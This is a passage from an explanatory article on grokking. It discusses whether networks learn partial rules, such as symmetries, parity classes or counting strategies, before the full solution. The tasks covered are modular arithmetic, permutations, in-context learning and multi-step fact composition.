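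The network's design may explain why these results differ. Power and colleagues found that operations in which order doesn't matter tend to need less data than closely related ones in which it does. They suspected this was partly because a transformer can easily learn to ignore the positions of its inputs. A network that ignores position from the start would reach accuracy f as it memorises, so the swap rule would not be a stage between memorising and generalising.

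Lieberum's 50% is therefore weak evidence of an intermediate stage. His network had also started to generalise before it finished memorising, so some of that accuracy could have come from the true rule. To distinguish the true rule from mirroring, one would score the unseen pairs whose mirror images are in the training set separately from the other unseen pairs.

The swap rule helps little when order matters. Only about 6% of pairs of permutations of five objects give the same result in either order, so the rule can't explain the long, slow rise in accuracy that preceded grokking in Lieberum's permutation run. Division has a similar shortcut, since x/y is the reciprocal of y/x. With half the table in training, a network that used this shortcut could get about half of the unseen problems right. Power and colleagues' division network generalised very little in its first 100,000 steps, so it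 apparently didn't use the shortcut.

### When symmetry amounts to the whole rule

*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (Hwang and Park, 2026) gives symmetry a much larger role. It describes grokking in three stages. The network memorises, then learns the task's symmetries, then arranges its embeddings in a regular shape. For addition, the symmetries are the swap rule and associativity, which says that (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). Hwang and Park measured how much the network's predictions differed between inputs that should give the same answer. Over 20 runs per task, runs in which this difference fell below a certain level reached perfect test accuracy and the others did not, though the boundary was not perfectly sharp.

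Test accuracy rises during this stage, not after it, which counts against calling it intermediate. This is expected, because associativity determines far more sums from those already learned than the swap rule does. Suppose a network has learned the 113 sums of the form 1 + n. Associativity then gives 2 + n as 1 + (1 + n), 3 + n as 1 + (2 + n), and so on through the whole table. A network that fits its training data and follows associativity everywhere has practically learned addition.

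Hwang and Park also added a penalty for breaking the symmetries, which made networks generalise sooner, by up to a factor of 100 in a two-layer network without weight decay. They take this as evidence that learning the symmetries causes generalisation. However, the penalty gives the network information about the rule beyond what the training answers contain, so the speed-up does not show that networks normally learn the symmetries first.

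Hwang and Park's other tasks are a better test of Shah's claim. In one, the network learns to compare people's ages, heights or weights from examples of who exceeds whom. This task has many partial rules, since a network that has learned only that someone is among the oldest can answer most questions about that person's age. In another, the network predicts the distance between points on a graph, and the rough position of each point rules out many answers. Hwang and Park report the same three stages on these tasks, with differences in timing and sharpness, so a task with many partial rules can apparently still produce grokking.

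### Smaller problems inside the task

Algebra helps to identify which arithmetic tasks have partial rules. What follows is reasoning about the tasks, not a finding about trained networks.

In addition modulo 6, whether the answer is odd or even depends only on whether each input is odd or even. A network that used only this rule and otherwise guessed would choose among three answers instead of six, so its accuracy would rise from 1/6 to 1/3. If it instead used only the inputs' remainders after division by 3, it would choose between two answers, with an accuracy of 1/2. The two rules together determine the answer.

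This fails for a prime modulus. At modulus 113, an even number plus an odd number should be odd, but 112 + 1 is 0, which is even. More generally, an exact rule of this kind has to sort the numbers into classes of equal size, and that size must divide the modulus, but a prime has no suitable divisor.

| Task | What the smaller rule determines | Answers left | Accuracy if the network then guesses |
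|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | Nothing | 113 of 113 | 0.9% |
| Addition modulo 6 | Odd or even | 3 of 6 | 33% |
| Composing permutations of five objects | The sign | 60 of 120 | 1.7% |
| Division modulo 97, without zero | Whether the answer is a square | 48 of 96 | 2.1% |
| Division modulo 97, without zero | The answer up to a change of sign | 2 of 96 | 50% |

The rules in the last two rows work even though 97 is prime. Every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of one fixed number, and dividing powers means subtracting exponents modulo 96. For a network that receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, division modulo 97 without zero is therefore the same task as subtraction modulo 96, and 96 has many divisors. Multiplication likewise becomes addition modulo 96, so it also has partly general rules, though not the ones Pope suggested when he used it to illustrate his circuits.

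Division modulo 97, the original, dramatic example of grokking, has exact partial rules, which counts against the strict form of Shah's claim. A weaker version still stands, in which partial rules exist but networks make little use of them. Even that version needs qualifying for permutations, because the network trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned a permutation's sign before it finished memorising.

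The published comparisons of prime and composite moduli are indirect. Power and colleagues found that subtraction and division modulo 97 needed about the same amount of data, and presented this as a sign that the two tasks are equivalent. Strictly, though, division modulo 97 is equivalent to subtraction modulo 96, so the result compares a prime modulus with a composite one. The many partial rules available modulo 96 did not noticeably reduce the data required. Networks may still have used those rules during training, since a rule that raised accuracy from 1% to 2% would barely show on a plot.

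*Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* also trained networks on addition modulo 20 and 21. After grokking, the main patterns in the last layer's weights grouped the 20 numbers into five clusters of four and, in another view, four clusters of five. With modulus 21, clusters of three and seven appeared. A wave that completes four cycles in 20 steps has the same value at 0, 5, 10 and 15, so it distinguishes numbers only by their remainder after division by 5. A single wave can therefore be an exact rule for a smaller problem, but only if the modulus is composite, because with a prime modulus every wave separates all the numbers.

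The clusters became visible only some time after grokking. If the networks had learned the smaller problems first, one might expect the clusters to appear earlier. But this method shows the largest patterns in the weights, so it could miss a small early component that was already affecting the answers.

### Partial rules for a prime modulus

The algebra excludes only exact rules about a property of every answer, so a rule can still be right in one region of the table. For example, at modulus 113, ordinary addition without wrapping round is right for about half of the table. This rises to 75% if the numbers run from −56 to 56 instead of from 0 to 112, because the total then stays within the range for 9,577 of the 12,769 pairs.

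So even addition modulo a prime has a substantial partly general rule, but it may be a poor intermediate step. The network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, so it would first have to learn their order. If it arranged them in order on a circle, sums would wrap around automatically and the rule would be right everywhere, whereas on a line it would have to memorise the exceptions. With 30% of the table in training, there would be about 960 exceptions. Shah estimated that memorising roughly 500 to 1,000 examples takes as many resources as the full algorithm, so memorising the exceptions alone could take as many as the complete solution.

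This is a better defence of the two-circuit view than the claim that no partial rule exists. It is weaker with 1,532 training pairs, as in the detailed semi-grokking run, because only about 380 would be exceptions and the partial rule might be able to compete.

Power and colleagues also trained networks to divide x by y if y was odd and subtract y from x if y was even, all modulo 97. A network that learned only subtraction would be right on about half of the table. Networks did generalise, but the published result gives the best accuracy reached with each amount of data, not the order in which the networks learned the two operations.

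### Tasks where a simpler rule comes first

Varma and colleagues expected realistic tasks to involve many families of circuits instead of two. They added that efficiency is harder to define in such tasks because no single family gets all the training data right. Parameter norm would also be only one of several constraints, since circuits may compete for limited space and interfere with one another.

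In-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from the text it is reading, is a clear case of a simpler rule coming first. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman et al., 2024) trained transformers on sequences from randomly generated Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The best strategy is to look back at what followed earlier copies of the current symbol. A simpler strategy is to count how often each symbol has appeared so far, which works better than guessing but ignores their order.

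The networks began by treating all symbols as equally likely, then learned the counting strategy, and later switched rapidly to the better one. Counting is a partly general rule in Pope's sense, because it improves predictions on new sequences without being the full solution. But Edelman and colleagues also found evidence that learning it may delay the full solution. This is not strictly grokking, because the networks were not memorising a fixed training set and then failing on a test set.

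Also in 2024, Park, Lubana and colleagues studied a related task in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. Their sequences came from a limited set of Markov chains, so a network could either recognise a chain it knew or work out the probabilities from the sequence itself. It could do either using counts of single symbols or of pairs, which makes four strategies. The length of the sequence, the amount of training and other conditions determined which one dominated. Memorising and generalising are too few categories to describe such a network, because a strategy that recognises known chains from symbol counts contains some memory and some general method.

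The changes also do not always make a network more general. The competition can make in-context learning temporary, so that the network later relies on the chains it knows. Singh and colleagues similarly found that without weight decay, in-context learning gave way to answers stored in the weights, while with weight decay it stayed strong. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains this result too, since weight decay should favour the more general method if the dataset is large enough, but this remains a hypothesis.

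Two studies of language learning use the word grokking more loosely. In 2023, Murty and colleagues found that transformers could learn to follow the hierarchical structure of sentences long after their accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences had levelled off. The networks were already doing more than memorising before then, since they could handle unseen sentences of the familiar kind. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv and colleagues reported in 2025 that the ability to copy earlier text lagged behind the fall in training loss and then improved abruptly. Here one skill lags behind general progress, whereas grokking usually means that test accuracy lags behind training accuracy on the same task.

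### Combining facts in several steps

Multi-step reasoning comes closer to the original form of grokking. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave transformers 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. Each fact linked one entity to another, as in "Barack's wife is Michelle". The network also had to answer two-step questions, such as when Barack's wife was born, which requires identifying Michelle and then finding a fact about her.

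The training data included every fact, but 2,000 of the facts never appeared in two-step training questions. The team tested the network on two-step questions about these 2,000 facts. They also converted the network's internal state at each layer into a predicted entity, to see whether the network had found the intermediate one.

The network fitted its training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to find the correct intermediate entity for test questions consistently. It then learned to use that entity to get the answer, and accuracy stabilised only after a million steps. This is direct evidence of a middle stage, but what the network learned at that stage is only a component of the solution, because finding the intermediate entity does not by itself answer the question.

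He and colleagues argue that the network formed the two-step method early in training, for facts seen in two-step questions, and that grokking later extended it to the reserved facts. If so, the early circuit was general for some facts but useless for others until further training widened its coverage. This is closer to Pope's view than to a switch from a lookup table to a complete rule, although Pope's view involves several circuits merging rather than one circuit covering more facts. However, all the test questions involved reserved facts, so the experiment does not show how well the early circuit handled new combinations of familiar facts.

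The network learned the same method faster, within 300,000 training steps, when the team made the training data more varied. They added questions that paired each reserved fact with an ordinary fact, using the reserved fact in the first step of some questions and the second step of others.

When He and colleagues added only questions with the reserved facts in the second step, training produced a curve that looked like grokking, but the network did not get its answers through the intermediate entity. They call this "fake" grokking. High accuracy on unseen questions therefore does not show that a network uses the intended rule.

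They then trained the networks further on 2,000 new facts and 8,000 old ones. The network that had grokked naturally could immediately use a new fact in the first step of a question if the second step used an old one. When the new fact came second, it still found the intermediate entity but failed to give the answer. The "fake" grokked network memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

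So even the naturally grokked network passed the original test with a rule that was only partly general. Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible questions, so a network that answers all of them correctly can't fail on a new one. Researchers can always ask new questions about facts, so whether a circuit counts as general depends on which questions they ask. The results apply only to transformers that reuse the same parameters in successive layers. He and colleagues note that standard transformers seem unable to generalise in this way at all, because their later layers never learn to look up facts about the entities that their earlier layers produce.
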